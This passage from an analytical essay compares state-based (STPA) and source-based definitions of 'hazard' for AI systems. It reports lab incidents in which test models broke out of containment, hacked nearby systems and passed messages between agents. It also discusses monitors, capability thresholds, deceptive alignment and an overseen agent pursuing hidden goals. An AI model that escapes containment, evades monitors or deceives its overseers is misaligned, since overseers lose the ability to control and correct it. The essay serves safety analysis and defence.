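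Dobbe would count such investigations as part of the control structure, along with audits and systems for reporting problems. He cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when under pressure to cut costs. A constraint that holds on the first day may therefore not hold a year later. OpenAI similarly observes that several harmless-looking changes to its own networks can combine to open a gap. A developer can measure a model's ability once, but has to keep checking the state of a test environment.

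### Measures that act on the model

Most of the measures the two companies announced restrict the states the system can enter. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and promises to secure its test environments, monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors' work more rigorously. Three of the four parts of OpenAI's plan (containment, monitoring and incident response) concern the system around the model.

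The remaining part of OpenAI's plan is alignment, which acts on the model itself. Alignment is a reasonable way to control a source, and it shows that "have less of it" need not mean less ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a model's harmful tendencies as hazards too, and a developer can try to reduce those while the model gets more capable. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment that used the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face attack and added tempting ways to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, tried to break in during 56% of tests. Astra, a newer model with much stronger cyber skills, never tried.

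Barriers would be less necessary if a tendency could be reliably removed. But OpenAI modelled the new test on an attack it had already studied, so a score of zero on it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to temptations that nobody thought to include. OpenAI describes alignment training as one layer of safety, and adds monitors that stop Astra when it seems to exceed its authority.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This follows from the problem with "can", because each improvement in ability may turn a contained test into an uncontained one. An engineer who works only on barriers has to improve them at least as fast as other people improve the models.

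Malicious actors are different because training the model can't change what they want. OpenAI lists them as one of two pathways to severe cyber harm from Astra; the other is unauthorised actions by the model. Its safeguards against malicious actors restrict what they can obtain. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors for misuse, sets stricter limits on accounts that seem risky, and initially gives only a small group of testers the most advanced functions. Fewer malicious actors should end up with a working attack, even if their number stays the same.

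### What a capability threshold triggers

Several AI companies use *capability thresholds* to decide when to add safeguards. These are levels of measured ability at which a company's policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company applied the cyber thresholds to Astra in September.

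Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development.

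The general form of such a rule is

if c(m) ≥ θ, then s must stay in R,

where c(m) is the measured ability of model m, θ is the threshold, s is the state of the system and R is the set of states that the policy allows. The condition before the comma concerns a source, and the requirement after it concerns a state. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the same "if-then" structure as a pair of indicators, one for the level of risk and one for how well the safeguards work. An STPA constraint has no first half. It says that s must stay out of the hazardous states whichever model is running.

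OpenAI's rules of August 2026 follow this pattern. The first column of the table lists the triggers, and the second lists what OpenAI then requires.

| Trigger | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests that involve tools |
| Astra may have reached the Critical level | Monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools |
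| A workload involves Astra or a cyber model | The strictest isolation and network controls |
| Any other workload is related to cybersecurity | The same strict controls |

The last row is closer to STPA because the kind of work, rather than the strength of the model, triggers the controls. Under this rule, a cyber test like Anthropic's would get strict controls even with a fairly weak model.

A rule triggered by ability can also take effect too late. OpenAI tests a model to determine whether it has crossed a threshold, so the test environment has to be safe before anyone knows the result. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills might get past the company's isolation and monitoring if it could also work autonomously for long periods. The framework required safeguards against such a model for large-scale *internal deployment*. The July tests ran in an isolated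 environment, but without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The company had identified the right source of harm more than a year earlier, but its barriers around the tests were still too weak.

### Why developers measure ability anyway

A developer can measure a model's ability before releasing it, but can't observe all the states its customers will put the model in, because many of the systems they will use it in don't exist yet. OpenAI makes measurability one of its five criteria for tracking a capability. It treats any single result as a lower limit, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model, but a lower limit is still useful for deciding that a model needs protection.

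The developer also doesn't have to be certain before acting. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It added monitoring before it had confirmed this, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. An analyst looking for hazardous states would have needed much longer to examine every system in which Astra might run.

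One threshold can therefore cover many states that nobody has listed. Before May 2026, an analyst at OpenAI might well not have listed "agents leave each other messages in a service meant for installing software" as a hazard. A rule that tightens isolation and monitoring for every strong model could still prevent the harm. This is an advantage over a list of hazards, which Leveson admits is not guaranteed to be complete.

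The advantage applies only to abilities that someone has chosen to measure. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the policies concentrated on categories chosen in advance. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Still, they suggest that thresholds help much more with unforeseen uses of a known ability than with unforeseen abilities.

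Safeguards can use a lot of computing power, which is another reason to make them depend on a model's ability. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Using that much on a model too weak to hurt anyone would be wasteful, and requiring the monitoring only above a threshold of ability avoids this.

The argument from cost is strong for continuous monitoring but much weaker for checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet, which costs far less. Anthropic's models needed no advanced skills to do harm once the connection was open. A developer has good reason to set a threshold for how strong the barriers around a test must be, but little reason to set one for checking that the barriers are there.

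## What state-based hazard analyses of AI systems have produced

Keeping an AI system out of hazardous states requires first listing those states. A few researchers have used STPA to do this for systems as different as a research agent and a sepsis alarm. They all quote Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard, but some of the hazards they list don't fit it.

### A research agent inside an AI company

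In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI agent that runs experiments for the company that built it and can read the company's confidential code. The company is imaginary, because he took the set-up from a published sketch of a safety case. He worked alone, on a research fellowship. He defined the system as the whole company, including the agent, its users, the safety staff and the other models that check the agent's work, but excluding the internet.

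Mylius lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. He assumes that threat modelling has already produced 18 hazards, and lists four of them: the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, opens unauthorised channels, hides sensitive data in harmless-looking output, or installs backdoors. He analyses only the first, and its inverse is the constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

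His paper shows 15 candidate unsafe control actions for four commands but doesn't give a total. He traces four of the 15 to their causes. In one, the safety staff take too long to shut the agent down after it tries to leak data. The causes he suggests include commercial pressure to finish the research and security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. Staff at OpenAI made the same type of error before the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who lists only the model's dangerous abilities has no reason to include a late shutdown.

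Two of the other three are really correct commands that fail to have their effect, rather than unsafe commands. In one, the software gives the right command to reset the agent's memory, but the reset doesn't work. In the other, it rightly asks a person to review the agent's work, but the reviewer wrongly approves it. Leveson and Thomas would deal with both in the last step of STPA.

The hazards also depart slightly from the method. The system is the company, but the subject of every printed hazard is the agent, which is one component. "The company discloses confidential code to outsiders" would describe the whole system, and it would also cover an employee who pastes the code into an outside chatbot. Mylius probably used the narrower wording because his hazards come from a threat model, which starts with a suspected source of harm. An analysis that defines hazards as states can therefore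 still include a source of harm in their wording.

Mylius claims that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, though he says other systematic methods might find the same ones. He compares STPA with the safety case sketch, which he says was not meant to be exhaustive. Adding to an incomplete sketch is fairly easy, so the comparison is weak evidence that STPA works better than other careful methods.

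### Three changes in a glossary

Mylius quotes the definition from Leveson and Thomas's handbook in full in his main text, but his glossary defines a hazard as a state that, "together with specific environmental conditions can lead to an incident or loss". He also describes "vulnerability" as equivalent to "hazard" but more common in security. The glossary definition differs from the handbook's in three ways, each of which affects what an analyst would list as a hazard.

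Changing "will lead" to "can lead" makes more states count as hazards. An idle agent with access to secret code *can* lead to a loss, because it might send the code to somebody later. Under a strict reading of "will lead", the idle state is not a hazard if the agent still has to act before anything leaks. The looser wording has the advantage of covering the starting state of Ladkin's machine, from which most of the accidents came. But it also removes the distinction Ladkin thought worth keeping, between states where the system must make a further move before a loss and states where it need not. Almost any state of a useful agent can lead to a loss, so the analyst has to rely on the rule that a hazard must be something to prevent.

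Dropping "worst-case" tends to have the opposite effect. In the notation used earlier, it lets the analyst shrink E and so leave hazards off the list. Suppose the agent opens an unauthorised channel that no outsider knows about. An analyst who considers the worst case has to imagine a competitor listening, but one who considers "specific" conditions may choose an ordinary day, when nothing happens.

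Treating vulnerability as equivalent to hazard confuses a weakness in part of a system with a state of the whole system. In the invented email assistant, the model is vulnerable to hidden instructions in every session, but how often the hazardous combination occurs depends on the design. If the two words meant the same thing, all three designs would seem equally hazardous. Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation would also stop making sense, because it multiplies hazard by vulnerability.

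Mylius probably didn't intend the altered wording as a proposal. The glossary's entry for an unsafe control action keeps both "worst-case" and "will lead", and his analysis doesn't depend on the change. But a reader who copies the entry for "hazard" gets a definition very close to the broader US military one of 1977.

### Loss of control as a broken constraint

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, keep Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard word for word and list its three criteria. Their glossary loosens the definition of an unsafe control action to one that "can lead" to a hazard. This matters less than loosening the definition of a hazard would, because STPA already counts a command as unsafe even if somebody might recover from it.

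Barrett and colleagues study "loss of control" over AI, a phrase that some researchers use for the sudden escape of a powerful system and others for society's gradual dependence on AI. Some researchers count loss of control as a harm in itself, but more see it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. Following STAMP, Barrett and colleagues say that people have lost control of a system when it no longer operates within its safety constraints. This definition covers both an escaped superintelligence and a chat filter that misses a threat. It lets engineers study the problem on existing systems, though people who worry mainly about escape may feel that it shifts attention to a different problem.

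The paper's main product is a table of about two dozen ways in which features of AI, such as deception or speed, could defeat a human controller. Every row lists the same hazard, "System safety constraint X not met", and analysts replace X with a constraint from their own system. Usually the hazard is stated first and the constraint second, but here the order is reversed. The two are logically interchangeable, but the hazard does not specify what would go wrong until analysts fill in X. In effect, the table is a list of causes, and Barrett and colleagues offer it as prompts for the last step of STPA.

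One state-based hazard analysis examines an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The system consists of the agent, the intelligence officers who receive its flags, and the overseers who sample its output and update it. The analysis has one loss (a bomb explodes in a crowded area), one hazard ("unidentified bombing threat"), four unsafe control actions and 13 scenarios. In one scenario, the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and so make the wrong correction.

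The hazard is worded a little awkwardly, since the bombing threat belongs to the environment and only the failure to identify it belongs to the system. "The system has not flagged a conversation in which people are planning a bombing" would be clearer. More seriously, the analysis needs a second hazard, such as "the system flags people who are not planning an attack". It began with only the bomb, but several scenarios involve false alarms, and the closing table adds "people impacted by false alarms" to the losses. Tracing the scenarios back to the list of hazards should have revealed the gap.

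The same table describes one hazard as the system meeting a constraint on flagging "in a way that increases risk". If a constraint is the inverse of a hazard, meeting it rules the hazard out, so a constraint the system can meet while the danger grows must be the wrong one. The analyst may have written "flag every chat that contains these words" when the constraint needed was "flag every chat about a bomb plot".

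Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many rows of the general table fitted the case. This is less persuasive because they applied it themselves, to a hypothetical case. They did not compare their framework with any other, and they leave open whether it would work for superintelligent systems. It covers only human controllers of a process that contains an AI. It excludes cases where an AI is the controller, where hostile people interfere or where several agents interact, so it does not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

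### Three systems and nine boundaries

The most extensive application is older. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, which they have since revised, applied STPA to three real projects and turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The projects are:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis;
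- a Canadian research project on an artificial pancreas, in which an agent trained by reward sets each patient's insulin dose;
- platforms that generate images from text, which artists use to make storyboards.

Rismani led every analysis, and her co-authors reviewed them. For each project, she drew three boundaries around stages of development and use rather than around the model. This gave nine control diagrams. There are four losses for sepsis, four for insulin and six for images. They go well beyond injury and include patients' privacy, doctors' reputations and artists' creativity. The table covers five of the nine boundaries.

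| Project | Boundary | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Collecting and processing data | 5 | 9 |
| Sepsis alarm | Developing and evaluating the model | 5 | 12 |
| Sepsis alarm | Clinical use | 3 | 12 |
| Artificial pancreas | The device and its dosing agent | 2 | 17 |
| Text-to-image platform | Processing training data | 3 | 22 |

The two hazards for the artificial pancreas are giving a larger dose than the patient needs at the time and giving a smaller one. These are probably the best hazards in any of the studies, because they describe the whole device, nobody wants them to occur, and a doctor can see how either could kill. Each of the 17 unsafe control actions leads to one of these hazards, and the analysts trace the actions to seven scenarios, including a faulty glucose sensor and a badly designed reward.

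One hazard for the sepsis data is a mislabelled training dataset. Khlaaf's similar example, a dataset that under-represents some groups, was a cause rather than a hazard by the STPA criteria. The mislabelled dataset can be a hazard because the system here is the data team and its product, and the people who later build and use the model are part of the environment. In the worst case, the model's developers don't notice that the labels are wrong and the doctors trust the alarm. Drawing several boundaries helps here because it gives the data team a constraint that it can enforce.

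Counts from different boundaries are also hard to add up. The three boundaries in the sepsis analysis have 33 unsafe control actions in total, but a wrong label, a poor model and a late diagnosis may all belong to the same accident. For the design of the insulin agent, the hazards are wrong doses in a simulation, with no patient to hurt. Those doses lead to a loss only if somebody installs the agent in a device, so the analyst has to include the installation in the worst case.

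Rismani and colleagues define a hazard in three ways in one document. They first call hazards "potential sources of harm", later call them states or conditions that "could be a potential source of harm", and quote Leveson and Thomas's definition in the guideline. The second definition is the weakest, because almost any state could be a potential source of harm. It covers one of the hazards they list, a model that is not interpretable. A hospital might knowingly accept such a model if it were accurate enough, and the lack of interpretability would then not be a state to prevent.

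They claim that PHASE lets analysts find dangers that no audit of a single component would reveal. For example, the sepsis model might pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death because a doctor misreads the alarm. They also claim that it helps analysts trace a harm to whoever could have stopped it, account for social causes such as deadlines, and follow a system as it changes.

Graduate students on an ethics course tried an early version of the PHASE guideline, and Rismani and colleagues also presented it at workshops, including one at Stanford. They say the pilot with students helped them validate and improve PHASE. This suggests that newcomers can follow the guideline, but to know whether it works, we would also need to know how many real dangers the students found or missed.

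### What comparisons with other methods show

The method these studies most often compare with STPA is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each step or part could fail, scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for identifying unsafe system states without estimating their likelihood.

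*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems at three stages: processing the training data, integrating the model into a product, and an artist's use of it. One person led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each. FMEA produced failure modes with priority scores, and STPA produced unsafe control actions with safety requirements. The table above lists the 22 unsafe control actions that STPA produced for the first stage.

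The number of failure modes can't be fairly compared with that figure, because a single failure, such as a filter that lets violent pictures through, might correspond to several unsafe commands: the safety team sets no requirement, or sets it too late, or the product team chooses the wrong threshold. Rismani and colleagues instead compared the methods qualitatively, and found STPA a more structured way to look for sources of harm and better at finding dangers that arise from how a company organises its work. The analyst spent equal hours on each method, which makes the comparison fairer than many, but at each stage she applied the second method with what she had learned from the first.

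The result is modest evidence for the method, but it has the same limit as Leveson's comparisons on the Black Hawk and the naval vessel. STPA differs from FMEA in much more than its definition of a hazard, and FMEA analysts look for failures, not for hazards in the source sense.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version, DeepSTPA, on three attributes of the results and three of the process. DeepSTPA adds commands from the development process and from the finer workings of the machine learning component. It gave a more complete set of hazards, causes and mitigations than ordinary STPA, which found only some of the hazards, but it was slower and more complex.

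Both versions presumably use the same definition of "hazard", so the gain must come from the more detailed control structure. Since an analyst can find more by changing the method alone, any advantage STPA has over FMEA may not come from its definition of "hazard".

The hazards listed in the three applications are more direct evidence about the definition. Mylius, Barrett and Rismani all quote the same sentence from the handbook, yet their hazards include a wrong insulin dose, an agent's behaviour, an unidentified threat and an uninterpretable model. Barrett and colleagues even had the three criteria available. The definition therefore doesn't stop analysts from writing such entries, though it gives reviewers good grounds for correcting them.

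### Where the analysts had difficulty

Text-to-image platforms have no fixed use, so it is hard to say where the system ends. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to determine whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around the production of one kind of output, a video storyboard, from the first prompt to publication. A hazard such as spreading false or harmful content can then be controlled through the choice of prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. However, the analysis covers only storyboards, not the platform's other uses, and the same problem arises with any general-purpose model.

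Under the PHASE guideline, analysts also consider how much they know about each part of the system when they draw the boundary. This is sensible advice for a small team, but it departs from Leveson and Thomas's rule. The analysis may then omit a dangerous part that the designers could change, because nobody would talk to the analyst about it.

Whether a model counts as a controller can depend on how people are required to use it. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback, and the doctor sits at the top of the control diagram. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a command, and the software sits above the doctor. The 12 unsafe control actions for clinical use include alarms that are missing, false, late or too frequent. If doctors could ignore the alarm, these four would be feedback errors and would move to the list of scenarios, apparently leaving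 eight unsafe control actions. The number of unsafe control actions is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, because it can change while the software and its error rate stay the same.

STPA analysts normally expect the controller to enforce the constraint, but an AI may understand the danger better than its controller does. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the chat-monitoring agent learns to recognise bomb plots from better signs than the keywords its overseers chose. The overseers notice that it ignores some keywords and force it to use them, which makes an attack more likely. In another scenario, the agent ignores certain chats because it has goals of its own. The overseers' samples might look much the same in both scenarios, but they would need to respond in opposite ways. STPA analysts would call the overseers' mistake a flawed process model, but that category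 doesn't help the overseers work out which case they are in.

AI systems also change after the analysis. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and new uses could outpace the safeguards, which they consider a class of scenario that ordinary STPA doesn't usually cover. The analyst can revise the control diagram if somebody notices the change and there is time to do the work.

Each stage of the text-to-image analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people needed to find out how the systems work. For the artificial pancreas, the lead analyst met regularly with two specialists for months. At 10 to 12 hours each, nine boundaries would take 90 to 108 hours of analysis alone, which is little for a medical device but a lot for a team that changes its model every few weeks.

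Mylius argues that companies could reuse much of an analysis from one product to the next. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. He estimates that people who already work in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. He suggests that a company start with one or two people and a single threat, and record the trial's costs and results. He also expects language models to do part of the work, because STPA divides it into small tasks that people can check, though he cites a warning that such uses are still experimental. A company can save time by concentrating on its worst losses, but only after somebody has drawn a detailed control structure.

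## Where the source definition serves better, and how to use both

The source definition is useful because removing a source of harm can prevent accidents that nobody has thought of. It also lets the developer of a general-purpose model list hazards before knowing how customers will use the model, and it covers dangers from people and events that no designer controls. A less important advantage is that listing sources saves time, since the analyst doesn't have to draw a control structure.

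### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the plant had so much to leak because only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so most of it had to be recirculated, hot and under pressure. Ten years later a poisonous intermediate product leaked at Bhopal in India. Kletz writes that storing it was convenient but not essential. After the leak, many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals.

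In 1977 Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers now call his approach *inherently safer design*. Dennis Hendershot, in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), lists four strategies: substitute a safer material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions (such as by diluting or cooling), and simplify the process. One of Kletz's examples is a waterworks that controls acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve.

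Kletz distinguishes this from adding protection. A water spray works only if someone or something turns it on. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance worker can forget to put it back. A material that doesn't burn avoids both problems.

Hendershot takes his definition of a hazard from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. It is "an inherent physical or chemical characteristic" with the potential to cause harm, and his example is that chlorine is toxic to inhale. Engineers can reduce this hazard only by changing the material, the amount or the operating conditions, not by fitting a more reliable valve. The definition therefore leads them to ask whether the plant needs the chlorine.

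The state definition gives no such prompt. If everybody assumes that the plant needs 100 tonnes of chlorine, "the plant holds 100 tonnes of chlorine" belongs to N, the set of states the system needs to be in, and is never listed as a hazard. In a 1978 article that Hendershot quotes, Kletz complained that designers had usually given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory". An STPA analyst may still decide that the best way to avoid releasing chlorine is to have none, because the constraint doesn't specify how to meet it, but only if the analyst thinks to question N.

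Removing the chlorine also prevents releases from causes that nobody has found. Defining the hazard as the state "the plant releases chlorine" covers every cause too, but engineers then have to block each route to a release, and they can block only those they know about.

Supporters of the approach admit that it has limits. Kletz calls his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Hendershot finds it hard to imagine making petrol without a fire hazard, because the property that makes petrol useful also makes it dangerous. He also warns that a change made to reduce one hazard can increase another or create a new one. He writes that when the source has to stay, the important thing is to control it. A chapter on inherently safer design in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) likewise calls for the engineer to manage a hazard together with its accident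 scenarios. A chemical engineer who starts from a source therefore ends up studying states as well, unless the source can be removed altogether.

### Removing knowledge from a model

A language model's closest equivalent to a chemical inventory is what it has learnt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, as they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

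Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the targeted subjects, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore that knowledge, more than ten times as many as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress it after training. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions is like adding fire insulation, which somebody can remove, while filtering is closer to choosing a material that doesn't burn.

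The comparison fails in one important way, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. Filtering had removed the source from the model, but users could still supply it, as if anyone could drive a tanker of chlorine up to a plant that stored none. The state "a user gets dangerous help from the system" was still possible, and to prevent it the researchers needed a further safeguard that impaired the model's use of such information. Filtering and this safeguard together still failed when the researchers retrained the model and also supplied the information.

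Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering lowered performance on the targeted proteins and largely spared the rest, and the effect grew with model size. But a modest amount of further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

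Newer methods may make the removal last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model against the unwanted knowledge. In a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but the knowledge can still be restored.

Glarou and Jaggi tested their method on medical knowledge, as did Rathi and Radford (2026), who lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered single words and parts of words because removing whole documents would also throw out a lot of harmless text. Medicine is a reasonable stand-in for dangerous knowledge in an experiment, but it also shows the petrol problem,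 since a hospital's chatbot would be useless without medical knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that the hazardous and harmless parts of dual-use subjects are hard to separate because they share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. The paper's method leaves the hazardous sentences in the training data and marks them. In Kletz's terms, this is meant to control the hazard rather than avoid it.

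Inherently safer design is therefore a strong argument for defining a hazard as a source of harm when the source can be removed and kept out. Dangerous knowledge can be only partly removed from a model, and it can hardly be kept out at all, at least when strangers can retrain the model or add to its prompt.

### Listing sources before the uses are known

O'Brien and colleagues had to choose what to filter before they trained their models, when no one could yet have built a product on them. A developer at that stage can list things that might cause harm in many future products, even though it can't describe the states of those products.

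Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a long catalogue of this kind for general-purpose AI, from training data and testing to deployment, cybersecurity and effects on society. They wrote it largely to support standards for the European Union's AI Act and placed it in the public domain so that standards committees can copy the text. They recommend using it as a checklist, which makes engineers less likely to overlook something. They don't claim that it is complete or that the entries matter equally, and they leave readers to analyse the risks in their own situations.

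They call the entries "risk sources" and define a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". In a footnote, they write that some standards use "hazard" and "hazardous situation" for "essentially the same concept", and that they have no strong opinion on which term to use. They also treat their risk sources as analogous to what other databases call "risks".

This lack of distinction matters little in a checklist, whose purpose is to remind people of things, but it would matter more once an engineer starts choosing controls. In the ISO chain, the response to a hazard such as chlorine is a smaller stock or a stronger tank, while the response to a hazardous situation such as people inside a chlorine cloud is an evacuation. Gipiškis and colleagues also count a safeguard's shortcomings as possible risk sources, so an entry may be a danger or a weakness in the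 protection against one. However, the words "in combination" improve on Guide 51's "potential source of harm", because they might lead an analyst to notice that the email assistant's three properties are dangerous mainly when they occur together.

Khlaaf would object to assessing a model before anyone has said what it is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she argues that a general model has so many possible applications that its risks are intractable. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it is unproductive to suppose that AI assessors must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

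Her solution comes from self-driving cars. An *operational design domain* describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. For AI in general, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including users, the subjects of the data and any human reviewers;
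- the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- the assets at stake, such as data or money.

Assessors go through every category, look for hazards that arise when categories interact, and repeat the assessment for each intended use. Her sample lists contain 17 applications, eight kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which give 2,584 combinations without counting the other two headings. Choosing health as the application reduces these to 152, which a team could work through.

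This is a good argument against claiming to have assessed a general-purpose model's risks by listing sources. It is weaker against making the list at all, because a developer has to decide what to filter and test before its customers have defined any domains. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies or restrict their users to a domain.

The two approaches suit different organisations. A model's developer can list sources of harm, and a hospital that builds on the model can define the domain and write down the states to avoid. Khlaaf concentrates on risk assessment partly because many organisations that use AI had no part in developing it. But this division of work can fail if the developer assumes the hospital will check for a danger and the hospital assumes the developer already has.

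### People and events that nobody in the system controls

Leveson and Thomas don't count attackers, weather and other outside conditions as hazards, but these can change how dangerous a system is even when the system stays the same.

The filtered models are an example, because whether an attacker can restore the missing knowledge depends partly on whether the attacker can get suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting it could be a serious obstacle. The research dataset they used is fairly harmless, yet it and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If somebody published a better dataset, every filtered model would immediately become easier to tamper with, even though no developer had changed anything. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that the risks of openly published models depend in part on the resources and goals of outsiders, and that developers may need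 to monitor more than their own models.

The state definition can also cover attackers and datasets, which belong in E, the set of environments the analyst considers. Analysts can still leave them out, as Barrett and colleagues did with hostile people. Listing outside actors and events is a sensible way to fill E and to decide when to revisit it.

That is a reason to make the list, but not necessarily to call its entries hazards. An AI developer that lists "terrorists" as a hazard has named something it can't act on, though other organisations may be able to. The police can pursue an attacker, and the keeper of a sensitive dataset can restrict who downloads it. For the dataset's keeper, "an unvetted person holds a copy" is a state of the system to prevent.

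### Safety engineers on both sides

Safety engineers disagree among themselves about what "hazard" means, so the two definitions do not divide them from AI researchers. Khlaaf and Hendershot both come from safety engineering, but Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition and Hendershot defines it as a property of a material. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in safety assurance, the field that produces safety cases, and they adopt Guide 51's source definition.

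Their main complaint is that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Developers tend to argue, shortly before release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use.

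Their case study sets out such an argument as a diagram, in a notation that they say three quarters of UK military aircraft used in 2014. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The top-level goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
2. The argument divides this goal by "hazardous event". The two examples are deceptive alignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities.
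3. For each of these, it divides the controls into those applied during development, at deployment and after deployment.
4. Each resulting goal needs evidence, which has to be data or results and not a further claim.

In a separate example, they explain how to reduce the risk from CBRN capabilities. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard, and only then to reduce its likelihood or severity. They say these capabilities can't be completely designed out because the training data is so large. They propose training the model on human feedback, followed by *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

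Kletz would probably spend longer on the first step. Removing all the dangerous knowledge may be impossible, but O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it with less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training data elsewhere, but their example moves from "not completely" to other measures within a few lines.

The case study also has a gap between its first two steps. Catastrophic impact is a loss and a CBRN capability is a source, but no goal describes the state in which the source is about to produce the loss. A developer could supply evidence for every control in the diagram without saying what condition those controls must prevent. Adding the goal "the system does not give an unvetted user working instructions for a weapon" would identify that condition. For deceptive alignment, the goal might be "operators do not act on a false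 report from the model". Testers could then look for the condition as well as check that the controls exist.

The paper is stronger on who is responsible. Feakins and colleagues recommend a *hazard log*, a record of the hazards an organisation must deal with, which can include assigned actions for each one. Together with a named risk owner, the log would make clear who has to enforce each constraint, which no definition of a hazard can do.

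### One record for both senses

An analyst can use both senses of "hazard" by giving each its own column in the record. Six columns are enough: source, system state, environmental condition, loss, constraint and owner.

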